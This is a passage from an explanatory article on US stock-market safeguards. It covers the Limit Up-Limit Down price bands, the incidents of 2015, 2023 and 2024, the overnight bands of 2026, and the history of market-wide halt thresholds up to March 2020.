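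For that reason, other venues may resume trading if a systems failure keeps the listing exchange from reopening the stock. They must wait at least ten minutes from the start of the pause, and the processor must first publish a new band. The band that caused the pause becomes the reference price, and the percentages are tripled for the first 30 seconds. In the example, the stock would resume with a band of 15 percent around $46.93, or $39.89 to $53.97. The extra width makes up for the missing auction, which would have set a price.

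If a stock is still paused in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange goes straight to the closing auction instead of reopening the stock. If that auction has not taken place by 4:05 p.m., all venues may trade the stock again.

### When trading stalls without a pause

If the best bid in the example were $46.50, below the lower band, and the best offer were $47.80, inside the bands, the stock would be in a straddle state and the 15-second clock would not run.

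Only the manual pause that the exchanges added in May 2012 can deal with this case. Each listing exchange writes its own procedures for when to use it.

An automatic pause would be simpler, but a gap between bid and offer that is routine for a small company's stock could mean that buyers have withdrawn from a large company's. To tell the difference, a program would have to compare the gap with what is usual for that stock at that time of day, and allow for any news. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, or about 4,150 on an average trading day, and pausing a stock for each one would have stopped trading in many stocks that were behaving normally.

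The LULD Operating Committee considers straddle states much less significant than limit states and pauses. It regards them mostly as a sign of wide quotes at the opening, and its data partly support this. In 2025, straddle states began about 13 times as often per minute in the first 15 minutes as in the middle of the day. But 59 percent of them occurred in the middle of the day, which is much longer. The committee also reports that some securities can spend a significant part of the day in a straddle state. That may be normal for thinly traded stocks, but the number of straddle states alone doesn't measure how many investors wanted to sell and could not.

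In January 2017 the exchanges asked the SEC to keep the Plan's rules on straddle states, which their pending amendment would otherwise have removed.

### How fast a price can fall

Because the band follows recent trades, it limits how fast a price can move but not how far. As a rough estimate, suppose a Tier 1 stock falls steadily and trades at an even pace. Its five-minute average then equals its price two and a half minutes ago. The reference price can be up to about 1 percent above that average, because it changes only when the two differ by at least 1 percent. The lower band is 5 percent below the reference price, so the stock can reach it by falling about 4 percent in two and a half minutes, or about 1.6 percent a minute. For a Tier 2 stock with a 10 percent band, the rate is about 3.6 percent a minute.

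A slower fall may never cause a pause. Take a stock that drops from $50 to $35 in an hour, or 25 cents a minute. The average stays about 62 cents above the current price, and the band moves down each time the average has dropped by 1 percent. When the stock reaches $35, it has lost 30 percent of its value without entering a limit state, and the lower band is still about 80 cents below it. Real prices move less evenly, and a burst of selling on the way down could still push the price to the band. If the same stock dropped $2.50 in a few seconds at the start, it would reach the band.

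A fast fall of 30 percent can also go through, with delays. If the paused stock in the example is now worth $35, the lower collar has to fall from $44.58 in steps of about $2.35. It passes $35 on the fifth extension, so the stock could reopen at that price 25 to 30 minutes after the pause began.

The SEC's 2012 order approving the Plan, published in the Federal Register, describes the bands as allowing fundamental price changes, but "in a manner that lessens the velocity of such moves". The bands limit speed because the exchanges cannot know what a company is worth. A sudden drop often means that buyers are briefly missing or that someone has made a mistake, and a short delay can fix both. A slow drop gives buyers time to step in, and if they still do not, the lower price probably reflects what investors think the company is worth.

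The speed of a price move is an imperfect signal, however. Bad news can justify a sudden drop, and then the pause mainly delays sellers who are right. A false rumour can also push a price down over several hours, and the bands don't protect people who sell in the meantime. A fixed limit would protect them, but it would also trap sellers whenever the news was true. The overnight bands that the SEC approved in August 2026 are due to start on 6 December and will use a fixed range for the whole session, with no automatic pauses (SEC, *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026).

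## How have the price bands performed, and what has gone wrong?

On most days the price bands act mainly on small companies' stocks, and few investors notice. In 2025 the exchanges declared 10,763 trading pauses, about 43 on an average day, in a market of nearly 11,000 securities. The LULD Operating Committee gives these totals in its yearly account to the SEC:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
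| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22% |
| Share of limit states that became pauses | 11.7% | 11.1% | |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +18% |

### Where the pauses fall

In 2025, about 89 percent of limit states ended without a pause. The share was roughly 98 percent for Tier 1 companies, which together had about 21 limit states a day and only one pause every two or three days. It was about 88 percent for Tier 2 company stocks above $3. One would expect this gap if more buyers are watching the large stocks.

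Those Tier 2 stocks made up 41 percent of all securities and about 65 percent of pauses. Stocks under 75 cents were the most likely to pause, and the 268 of them together had about seven pauses a day. If pauses were spread evenly within each group, a stock under 75 cents would pause about every 38 trading days, a Tier 2 stock above $3 about every 145, and a Tier 1 company roughly once a decade. Exchange-traded funds and similar products were 38 percent of securities but had only about 4 percent of the pauses.

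Pauses also began about five times as often per minute in the first 15 minutes of trading as in the middle of the day, when less overnight news remains to be priced in.

The committee concluded from this evidence that the bands need no recalibration, but the counts are weak support for that. They do not distinguish limit states that ended because a buyer arrived from those that ended because the seller cancelled, and a stock can leave one limit state and enter another moments later. They also omit prices after the pause, so they do not show how many pauses stopped a mistaken price and how many delayed a correct one. The most important limitation, as in the pilot, is that no comparable stocks trade without bands. Researchers have tried to work around this, with mixed results.

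A few volatile days can also account for much of a year's limit states. In 2024, Tier 1 company stocks had 28 "stock-days" (one stock on one day) in the committee's most volatile category. These averaged 135 limit states each and together made up about half of all limit states in Tier 1 company stocks that year. Fewer than half of these stock-days included a pause, so a stock can apparently spend much of a day repeatedly reaching its band without a five-minute pause.

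Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Quotes were 17 to 22 percent more volatile in 2025 in most groups, which would explain a rise in pauses, but most of the pauses were in Tier 2 company stocks, where average volatility fell by 1 percent even though the median stock became more volatile. There were 61 percent fewer straddle states in 2025 than in 2023, although the Plan's rules had not changed.

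### 24 August 2015

The bands had their worst day in their third year, on Monday 24 August 2015. Following a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped more than 5 percent soon after the US market opened. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025, and the paused securities included 327 exchange-traded products, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

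Funds were in trouble because dealers could not work out what the funds were worth. A dealer normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many large NYSE stocks opened late because the exchange's market makers were opening them by hand. S&P 500 futures, the dealers' usual hedge, had hit their own 5 percent limit and stopped trading a few minutes before the open. With some holdings not trading and the futures only just trading again, dealers bid low or stayed away. The iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, one of the largest funds in the world, briefly traded about 26 percent below its previous close, although its index had fallen only about a fifth as much.

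CME Group warned in 2011 that dealers in index products would withdraw if many stocks stopped trading at once. The events of 24 August broadly fit that warning, although late openings probably did more damage than pauses in the underlying stocks. Once trading in a fund paused, the dealers who might have bought it had to wait for the reopening auction while holding positions they could no longer adjust.

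SEC economists later studied why some exchange-traded funds paused and others did not. Of the 1,569 funds trading that morning, 302 moved far enough to pause. A fund's size, average daily trading, normal volatility and usual order book depth did not predict which ones. In a set of 20 very similar US stock funds, the economists could perfectly separate those that paused from those that did not using four measures: sudden jumps in volume, drops in liquidity, turnover, and how closely the fund moved with the S&P 500. With four measures and only 20 funds, a perfect fit after the event is weak evidence. The negative finding matters more, because the Plan sorts funds into tiers by average daily trading, which did not predict the pauses.

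The SEC's staff also published an 88-page research note about August 24. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, observed that the note was factual and made no recommendations, which left the exchanges to propose fixes. NYSE hired McKinsey to interview market makers, brokers and fund issuers about what had gone wrong. In early 2016, NYSE stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

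### Repairs to the open and the reopening

One fault was in how the first reference price of the day was set. If the listing exchange opened a stock with quotes but no trade, the data processor used the midpoint between the bid and the offer. That works when the two are close together, but on 24 August they often were not.

Suppose a fund is worth about $40, but dealers are so uncertain that the best bid is $20 and the best offer is $48. At the time, the Plan doubled the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading, so a Tier 1 fund had a band of 10 percent either side of the $34 midpoint, or $30.60 to $37.40. A buyer willing to pay the fair price of $40 could bid only $37.40, and that bid started a limit state. If no one would sell at that price, the fund paused for rising too fast, even though it was only returning to its fair price.

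In April 2016 the SEC approved an amendment that replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. If the fund in the example had closed at $42, its band would have run from $37.80 to $46.20 and trades at $40 could have gone ahead. The closing price doesn't reflect overnight news, but a stock with important news usually attracts enough orders for an opening auction, which then sets the reference price.

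The reopening process was also flawed. In 2015 an exchange could restart trading in a stock while some market orders to sell were still unfilled. Those orders went into ordinary trading, pushed the price back to the band and caused another pause. The January 2017 amendment introduced the widening collars and the extensions to prevent this, so that one longer pause could replace several.

The exchanges then turned to the double-width bands at the open. These were meant to avoid needless pauses while prices settled, but they gave the least protection when bad prices were most likely. In April 2019, as part of the amendment that made the Plan permanent, the SEC approved ending the double-width bands at the open for all stocks, and at the close for Tier 2 stocks above $3. The change took effect in February 2020, weeks before the market-wide halts of March 2020 tested it.

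The change seems to have caused little disruption in ordinary trading since then. In 2025, the whole market had about seven pauses a day in the first 15 minutes. The old bands would presumably have led to fewer pauses and more trades at prices 5 to 10 percent away from the reference price.

Most other amendments have been administrative. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Twenty-Sixth Amendment* (2026), for example, concerns an exchange's name change. The exchanges can also adjust their own auctions without amending the Plan. In February, the SEC (2026) published a notice covering NYSE American's new reference prices for its opening and post-halt auctions.

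### The amendment that the SEC refused

In September 2024, the SEC rejected the exchanges' proposal to move nearly all funds into Tier 1, which would have halved the bands of thinly traded funds. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024), the exchanges had estimated that narrower bands would have blocked trades worth between $36.8 million and $711.1 million in the period they studied. In most cases the price had moved back when measured five and ten minutes later, which suggested that the investors had traded during a brief price gap.

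In the first version of this test, the exchanges compared the price of each trade with the midpoint of the quotes some minutes later. This was flawed because a seller normally trades at the bid, which is below the midpoint, so the price would seem to recover even if the market never moved. The exchanges repeated the test using the midpoint at both times and still found that prices moved back more than 60 percent of the time. That is decent evidence for narrower bands, but it also means that a large minority of the blocked trades would have been at prices that held.

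The exchanges made a weaker argument when they credited narrower bands for the steadier quotes and fewer limit states of funds that had moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Funds move up because people have started to trade them more, and heavier trading tends to steady quotes by itself.

BlackRock, the Investment Company Institute and SIFMA supported the proposal. Several individual investors opposed it, mostly because they thought exchanges should interfere less with prices. One argued that orders would pile up at the edge of a tighter band and cause a sharper move when trading resumed. The SEC decided that the exchanges, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the change met the legal standard.

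### 24 January 2023

On the evening of 23 January 2023, NYSE staff switched on the exchange's backup trading system to deal with a hardware problem and forgot to switch it off afterwards. The next morning the main system started up with the backup still running and, according to the SEC, wrongly treated the opening auctions in 2,824 securities as already done.

At 9:30 those securities, out of 3,421 listed on the exchange, went straight into ordinary trading. Orders that would have met in one large auction instead traded against whatever bids and offers were available. The error also removed the usual first reference price just as it made prices jump.

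About 84 of the stocks entered trading pauses, according to Investing.com's *NYSE busts 4,341 trades after 'manual error' caused wild price swings* (2023). The NYSE statement reprinted by Markets Media (2023) describes correcting the record for 84 stocks that had paused before 9:30:45, less than a minute after the open. The pause happened to help these stocks, because reopening gave them the auction they had missed.

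NYSE decided to cancel 4,341 trades in 251 stocks, Goodkind reported in *New York Stock Exchange blames 'manual error' for trading glitch*. Even if all 84 paused stocks were among the 251, about 167 stocks had trades bad enough to cancel but were never paused. The exchange also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant so they would not count towards the day's high and low prices.

The cause was what NYSE called a "manual error", in which someone forgot to switch off a backup system. Such mistakes will eventually happen, so the larger failure was that the exchange had no procedure for checking that the auctions had taken place, and staff did not notice at once that thousands were missing. The SEC found that this broke its rules on the reliability of exchange systems and fined the exchange $9 million in 2026 (GRC Report, *SEC Fines NYSE $9 Million After Systems Failure Disrupts Thousands of Trades*).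 Comparing the number of stocks open with the number of auctions completed at 9:30:01 would have exposed the problem.

### 3 June 2024

In 2015 and 2023 the bands were reacting to trouble elsewhere, but on 3 June 2024 the processor that handles NYSE-listed stocks published faulty bands from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. The Consolidated Tape Association, which oversees the processor, said a new software release might have been responsible.

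About 40 stocks paused. The strangest case was Berkshire Hathaway's Class A share, the most expensive on the US market. It had closed the previous Friday at $627,400, but shortly before 9:51 it traded at $185.10, an apparent loss of 99.97 percent. A correct band around Friday's close would have had a floor of about $596,000, and no venue should have allowed a trade below it.

NYSE cancelled every Berkshire trade at or below $603,718.30 from that minute, but the pause had already caused a second problem. Some customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers saw the $185 price and sent market orders to buy, presumably expecting to get shares for almost nothing. When trading resumed late that morning, those orders helped push the price as high as $741,971.39, about 18 percent above Friday's close. NYSE declined to cancel these trades, and Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million after covering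 much of its customers' cost. A pause gives people time to think, but this one also gave them well over an hour to place orders based on a false price.

Switching the processor to its second data centre fixed the immediate problem, mainly because that centre was still running the old software. In 2023, by contrast, a backup had caused the failure.

A simple check of the kind SIFMA requested in 2011 would have helped on 3 June, because a correct price band would not have let a $627,400 share trade at $185. Alternatively, each venue could calculate its own bands and compare them with the published ones. But venues that rely on their own numbers may disagree about whether a trade is allowed, and the single processor was meant to end that confusion. The drawback of a single processor is that when its bands are wrong, every venue applies the wrong limits.

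### Bands for the night

Until December 2026, overnight trading in US stocks took place only on private platforms and through brokers. When several exchanges decided to open from 9 p.m., the Plan did not cover those hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), dated 5 August, added temporary bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC received no comments on the amendment, compared with eighteen comment letters in 2011.

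The overnight bands use two reference prices: the official closing price and the last sale of a standard lot, usually 100 shares, as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $46 by 7:45 on poor results, it may trade between $36.80 and $60.00 all night. The exchanges wanted the second price because companies often release news after the close, and a band based on an outdated closing price could block trading at the new value.

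There is also a minimum width of $3 on each side for stocks that closed at $1 or more, and $1 for cheaper ones. The exchanges wanted to keep low-priced stocks from having bands of only a few cents. But the minimum overrides the 20 percent rule for any stock under $15, and it appears to leave stocks at $3 or less with no floor, because subtracting it from the price gives zero or less. So the cheapest stocks, which pause most often during the day, get hardly any protection from a collapse at night.

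If a price reaches the overnight band, trading inside the band continues and venues reject orders outside it, with no 15-second clock or automatic pause. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges explain that they expect too few people to be awake and trading for a reopening auction to work. They preferred not to stop trading automatically without a reliable way to restart it.

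The listing exchange may still choose to halt a stock, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band. Such a halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session, so a stock halted at 9:30 p.m. cannot trade for six and a half hours. The exchanges reject new orders during the halt, whereas during a daytime halt they collect them for the reopening.

Listing exchanges calculate the overnight bands and the processors only pass them on, because the processors were already making several large changes to their systems. The events of June 2024 make it easy to understand this caution about giving them more new software to write.

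The 20 percent figure comes from the private platforms, which had used it for some time. To estimate its effect, the exchanges examined trades on Blue Ocean, a platform that has handled roughly 85 percent of overnight volume (Randall, 2026, *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*). Blue Ocean already rejected orders 20 percent away from its own reference price, so the exchanges could not see how many traders had wanted to go further. Instead, they counted trades at least 18 percent away. By that measure, the bands would have affected no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 funds and 0.4 other stocks on an average night. Counting those trades is a sensible substitute for ordinary nights, but it gives little idea of a night like the one before 24 August 2015, when many investors might all want to sell beyond the limit.

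Overnight trading on the exchanges started on time, at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026). The price bands very likely started with it, because MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026), published two days earlier, includes them among the rules of the new session. But neither Associated Press nor Randall mentions the bands in covering the launch, and Nasdaq had told the SEC in May that the exchanges could open at night without them.

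The bands are unlikely to be tested often overnight at first, because overnight trading made up about 0.8 percent of the dollar value of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026. The exchanges also accept only limit orders at night, so nobody can send a market order into an empty book, as many traders did in 2010. Prices are still more fragile at night than during the day. The gap between bid and offer for S&P 500 stocks is about 3.1 times as wide, according to figures from the trading firm Citadel Securities that Randall cites.

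The exchanges plan to replace these rules by the end of 2027. The new bands would move during the night, as the daytime bands do during the day, and may be narrower and differ by tier. The first data on the current rules will come in the quarterly report on the Plan for early 2027.

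## Why are market-wide halts set at 7, 13 and 20 percent?

The exchanges have used four sets of thresholds for market-wide halts since 1988, each correcting the one before. The thresholds in force in 1997 halted trading too easily, and those in force in 2010 did not halt it at all. The present thresholds lie between those two sets and do not come from a formula. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms reviewed this history and conceded that nobody can set such levels with "surgical precision".

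### Fixed points in a rising market

In May 1988 a group of US financial regulators proposed halting trading in shares, options and index futures for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges adopted both thresholds that October. The Dow was then a little above 2,000, so these were falls of about 12 and 19 percent.

The regulators expected to review the points every quarter to keep them near 12 and 20 percent. In practice the points stayed the same for eight years while share prices rose. In July 1996 the exchanges halved the length of the halts but left the thresholds alone, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brings together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. With the Dow rising, the same number of points meant a smaller and smaller fall:

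| Date | Thresholds (points) | Fall in the Dow needed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 | 12% and 19% |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 | 4.5% and 7% |
| January 1997, old thresholds | 250 and 400 | 3.7% and 6.0% |
| January 1997, new thresholds | 350 and 550 | 5.2% and 8.2% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 and 550 | 4.5% and 7.1% |

Nobody had deliberately chosen to stop the market after a 4 percent fall. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval To Proposed Rule Changes* (1997) expressed "substantial doubt" that a fall of that size should halt trading, and approved raising the triggers to 350 and 550 points for one year. The SEC wanted higher triggers, but the stock, options and futures exchanges had to change theirs together, and these were the levels they had agreed on.

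The new upper threshold of 550 points was larger than the 508-point loss of 19 October 1987. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, objected that investors would find it disturbing to watch the market fall so far before trading halted. The SEC answered that 508 points had been 22.6 percent of the Dow in 1987, while 550 points was by then about 8 percent.

Markey also asked for milder "speed bumps" that would take effect before the halts, and the SEC replied that the NYSE already had some. One of them, the "sidecar", held back automated orders for baskets of stocks for five minutes whenever the main S&P 500 future fell 12 points. Like the halt thresholds, this trigger had become outdated. The NYSE had matched it to a CME price limit in 1988, but did not follow when CME raised its limit to 15 points and then 25. The sidecar switched on 37 times in 1997, and the orders it held were never lopsided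 enough to justify stopping trading in any stock.

### 27 October 1997

By Monday 27 October 1997 the Dow had risen above 7,700, and a fall of 350 points was only 4.54 percent. Investors worried that the financial turmoil in Asia would hurt American companies' earnings. At 1:59 p.m. the index came within seven points of the 350-point threshold and then recovered about 70. It fell again and crossed the threshold at 2:36, which set off the first market-wide halt since the rule began.

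Trading resumed at 3:06, and prices dropped quickly. At 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points. That triggered a one-hour halt with only half an hour of the trading day left, so the market closed early, with the Dow down 7.18 percent. The next morning the Dow lost another 2.6 percent by 10:06, then recovered and finished up 4.7 percent. The NYSE and Nasdaq each traded more than a billion shares that day, a record for both.

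For its *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the SEC's staff reconstructed the trading and interviewed the most active brokers and fund managers. The staff found small problems in some quotation systems but nothing like the breakdowns of 1987. The staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets asked firms how they had used the 30-minute halt, and most had just waited. They had no backlog of orders to clear and saw no need to check credit lines. After the halt, half of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE reopened within two minutes and 90 percent within seven, faster than on an ordinary morning a few days earlier.

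The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. On 13 October 1989 it lost 6.91 percent without triggering a halt, because the threshold, also set in points, was then a much larger percentage of the index.

The early close worried the staff more than the 30-minute halt. It did little damage that Monday, but on a day when many options and futures expire, it could have left firms with large positions that they could neither hedge nor unwind. The staff also suspected that fear of being locked in had sped up selling in the last 24 minutes of trading.

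They were judging a single event and knew that prices had bounced back the next day. Their evidence that the halt was unnecessary is still good, because it rests on how trading systems and firms had coped rather than on the rebound. It also exposed a more basic weakness than the use of points. Regulators had introduced the halts for days when trading breaks down, but the rule measured only how far prices had fallen. In October 1987 both happened at once, because the volume of selling overwhelmed the exchanges. Ten years later the exchanges could handle far more orders, and a fall of 4 or even 7 percent no longer threatened them. A percentage threshold would have kept pace with the Dow, but it could still have become outdated as the exchanges improved.

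### From 10 percent back to 7

In January 1998 the SEC told the Senate that markets "operate best when they are open" and that halts should be reserved for rare days of overload. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent, called Levels 1, 2 and 3, effective 15 April. The exchanges would convert the percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close over the previous month (SEC, 1998).

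The rule never stopped the market in the next twelve years. The Dow's 9.2 percent fall on 6 May 2010 was just short of Level 1. Even a 10 percent fall would not have caused a halt that afternoon, because Level 1 did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a group of former regulators, academics and industry figures, then advised the two agencies on what to change. Its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) favoured shorter halts, a later cut-off and a different index. On the percentages, the committee asked only that regulators reconsider them in light of high-speed trading and the new pauses in single stocks.

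The exchanges and FINRA agreed on 7, 13 and 20 percent in 2011 after consulting the regulators and the futures markets. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Amending Exchange Rule 80B* (2011) gives NYSE's reasons. The flash crash suggested that 10 percent might be too high, the halts had been triggered on only one day since 1988, and a smaller fall could still be serious enough to warrant one. The MWCB Working Group later described the choice as, in effect, splitting the difference between levels that had been too low and too high. This roughly fits the first two figures. The midpoint between the 4.54 percent fall that halted the market in 1997 and the 10 percent threshold set in 1998 is about 7 percent, and the midpoint between the 7 percent fall that closed it in 1997 and the 20 percent threshold set in 1998 is about 13.5 percent.

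The flash crash is a weaker argument for 7 percent than NYSE suggested. If the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow on 6 May, a 7 percent threshold with a later cut-off time would have stopped the market by 2:47 p.m., before Accenture traded at one cent. But it would also have shut the whole market for 15 minutes, although the indices began recovering within a few minutes. Price bands prevent one-cent trades without halting trading in every other stock.

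In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC wanted to go back to 10 percent, mainly because it feared that a closer threshold would draw prices towards it. The MWCB Working Group saw no need for the change. From 1962 to early 2021 the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent below the previous close on only 16 days, including the four days of the March 2020 halts. The other twelve were spread over half a century, or about one every four years. This shows that 7 percent halts are rare, but not whether the market needs a halt on such days. The staff answered that question for 1997 by looking at how trading had held up.

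### What changed in 2012, and why

The 2012 redesign altered nearly every part of the rule:

| | April 1998 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow (30 companies) | S&P 500 |
| Thresholds | 10%, 20%, 30% | 7%, 13%, 20% |
| Recalculated | Every quarter | Every day |
| Level 1 | 1 hour; 30 minutes from 2:00 p.m.; no halt from 2:30 | 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| Level 2 | 2 hours; 1 hour from 1:00 p.m.; closed for the day from 2:00 | 15 minutes; no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
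| Level 3 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

NYSE preferred the S&P 500 to the Dow because 500 stocks represent the market better than 30. The S&P 500 also moves closely with the E-mini and the largest exchange-traded funds, which makes it easier to coordinate halts across markets.

Percentage thresholds only partly fixed the problem of fixed point values, because they were converted to points once a quarter. If the Dow averaged 10,000 in the month before a quarter, the Level 1 threshold was 1,000 points for the next three months. If the Dow then dropped to 8,000, triggering the halt took a fall of 12.5 percent instead of 10 percent, even though the market was probably more fragile after the slump. The 2012 rule recalculates the thresholds daily, so the Level 1 threshold is always 7 percent.

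The old halts were long because the NYSE had once needed that time to reopen its stocks. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee suggested halts as short as ten minutes and worried that a long halt would add to traders' uncertainty. The NYSE also linked the length to the thresholds, since lower thresholds mean more halts and each one should therefore disrupt trading less. Fifteen minutes is enough for investors to read the news and send in orders, but only the 20 percent halt gives firms time to check one another's solvency.

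The cut-off is 3:25 p.m. because of the closing auction. On the NYSE, traders could not freely enter or cancel orders for that auction after 3:45. A halt that begins just before 3:25 ends just before 3:40, which leaves about five minutes to reopen. The committee's suggested cut-off of 3:30 would have left no time. The old cut-off of 2:30 had allowed for a 30-minute halt in the same way. According to the SEC (2011), the change also reduced the number of time periods from six to two, before 3:25 and after it.

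Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. NYSE gave no separate reason for this limit, but without it, an index hovering around a 7 percent decline could halt trading repeatedly.

The 2012 redesign kept the old Level 3 rule of closing the market for the day but lowered its threshold from 30 to 20 percent. A 20 percent fall is close to that of October 1987, when a night to settle payments would have helped more than a 15-minute halt. The new threshold also matches the daily limit that CME adopted for S&P 500 futures in 1998. Under the 1998 rules, if futures reached their 20 percent limit in the morning, shares could keep falling to 30 percent, and anyone who hedged with futures would have been unable to hedge the further fall.

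The market has less protection in the last 35 minutes of trading than during the rest of the day. After 3:25 p.m. only a 20 percent fall halts the whole market, and at 3:35 the price bands double for the largest stocks. In 2011 the SEC asked whether the exchanges should end trading early if the market fell suddenly by less than 20 percent late in the day. The exchanges kept the rule as proposed, which protects the closing auction.

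The exchanges adopted the halt rules as a pilot tied to the price-band pilot. When the price bands became permanent in 2019, the exchanges separated the two pilots and extended the halt rules a year at a time, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The SEC made the halt rules permanent in March 2022 with its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

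### From index value to halt

Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 5,000. At 7:00 a.m., and again at 8:00, the data processor for NYSE-listed stocks calculates the three levels from that close and publishes them:

- Level 1: 5,000 less 7 percent, or 4,650
- Level 2: 5,000 less 13 percent, or 4,350
- Level 3: 5,000 less 20 percent, or 4,000

S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index, and the exchange operator Cboe sends the processor a new value every second from 9:30. At 10:40:01 the value is 4,649. The processor sends a Level 1 breach message to its own subscribers and to the processor that Nasdaq runs, which passes it on. The listing exchanges then send a halt message for every security they list (more than 9,000 in total in 2020), and trading stops on every venue. The options exchanges also stop trading, under their own rules.

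Only the halt in index futures depends on people. CME does not subscribe to the processors' feeds. When a halt looks likely, NYSE opens a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators, and CME staff stop futures trading by hand when they hear of the breach. In March 2020 this took them about a minute each time.

At 10:55:01 the listing exchanges begin their reopening auctions. Under the 2012 rules, other venues could resume trading a stock on their own if its listing exchange had not reopened it within another 15 minutes. Many venues' rules now also require them to wait for new price bands, which in effect means waiting for the listing exchange.

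At 11:30 the index climbs to 4,700 and then slips back below 4,650. Trading continues because a Level 1 halt has already occurred that day. At 1:15 p.m. the index reaches 4,350 and trading stops for another 15 minutes. If the index reaches 4,000 at 2:20, trading ends for the day, including the after-hours session. The next day's levels are based on the new close. If that is 4,000, the levels are 3,720, 3,480 and 3,200, so the index could lose 36 percent in two days before trading closed early a second time.

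### Why an index and not something people trade

An index is a calculation that nobody can buy or sell directly. The MWCB Working Group considered tying the halts to the E-mini future or to a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, and compared both with the S&P 500 and six other indices.

Market-wide halts are tied to the S&P 500 index rather than to a traded product because one large order can push a single product's price away from the value of the shares behind it. On 21 December 2020, a burst of buy orders lifted SPY, the best-known S&P 500 fund, from around $365 to $378.46 before it fell back to $367.50, all in less than a second. If the halt rule used SPY's price, a similar burst of selling could halt the entire market. When the iShares S&P 500 fund briefly fell about 26 percent on 24 August 2015, a rule tied to its price would have stopped trading in every US stock for the day. Trading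 in a fund can also be paused, which would leave the halt rule without a current price.

Broader indices have a related problem because they include smaller companies, whose stocks are more likely to be paused or to open without a trade. S&P 500 stocks almost always open with a trade.

The S&P 500 understates the fall in the first minutes of a bad morning, because it takes in each stock's new price only once that stock has begun trading. The futures trade overnight and would reflect the fall sooner, at least until they reached their own limit. The index also depends on one company, and no regulator oversees it. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results, but the MWCB Working Group still called the index a single point of failure. It recommended a backup calculation by an independent organisation, which the company said it intended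 to arrange. That backup would not protect against a failure in the processor that watches for a breach, which published faulty price bands on 3 June 2024.

### Distance for the market, speed for a stock

Price bands respond to how fast a stock is moving, so a slow, steady fall may never pause an individual stock. The market-wide thresholds are measured from the previous day's close and stay fixed all day, so a 7 percent fall in the index halts the market even if it takes five hours. The last of the March 2020 halts came about two hours after prices began to slide.

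Because declines are measured from the previous close, an index that closed at 5,000 and rises to 5,100 the next morning must drop to 4,650, almost 9 percent below its peak, before trading halts. An index that loses 3 percent a day for ten days falls by more than a quarter without ever reaching a threshold. Only declines can trigger a market-wide halt, whereas price bands also limit sudden rises.

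For the whole market, the size of a fall is still a better measure than its speed. The halt is meant partly to let firms collect what investors owe their brokers and what brokers owe one another, and those amounts depend on how far prices have moved since the last settlement, not on how quickly. Speed is the better clue for a single stock, where the usual danger is a mistake or a brief lack of buyers. Fixed market-wide levels are also simple, since anyone can work out all three before the market opens.

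The two mechanisms leave a gap when the market falls fast and broadly but by less than 7 percent. If the index lost 6 percent in a few minutes, as it nearly did on 6 May 2010, many large stocks would reach their 5 percent bands at about the same time, but there would be no market-wide halt. As CME had warned, the paused stocks would also leave the index partly out of date, which could delay a halt that was due. In 2011 the SEC asked whether a large enough number of paused stocks should trigger a market-wide halt by itself. The exchanges adopted no such rule, and the March 2020 halts did not show whether one is needed, because at most three S&P 500 stocks had paused before each halt.

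## What happened when market-wide halts fired in March 2020?

For almost eight years after the SEC approved the 2012 halt rules, the S&P 500 never fell far enough to trigger them. Then, as COVID-19 spread through Europe and the United States, it fell 7 percent below its previous close on four of the eight trading days from 9 to 18 March 2020. Each time, trading stopped nationwide for 15 minutes. These were the first market-wide halts since October 1997.

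The market had been unsettled for two weeks. In the first three weeks of February the index moved by an average of 0.7 percent a day. It then lost 3.4 percent on 24 February and 4.4 percent on 27 February, and on 28 February investors traded about 19.4 billion shares, roughly as many as on the day of the flash crash. The index rose 4.6 percent on 2 March, when investors expected central banks to step in, but the rally did not last.

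### Four halts in eight trading days

The MWCB Working Group recorded the times and prices in its report of March 2021. The falls in this table are from the previous trading day's close:

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening auctions began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
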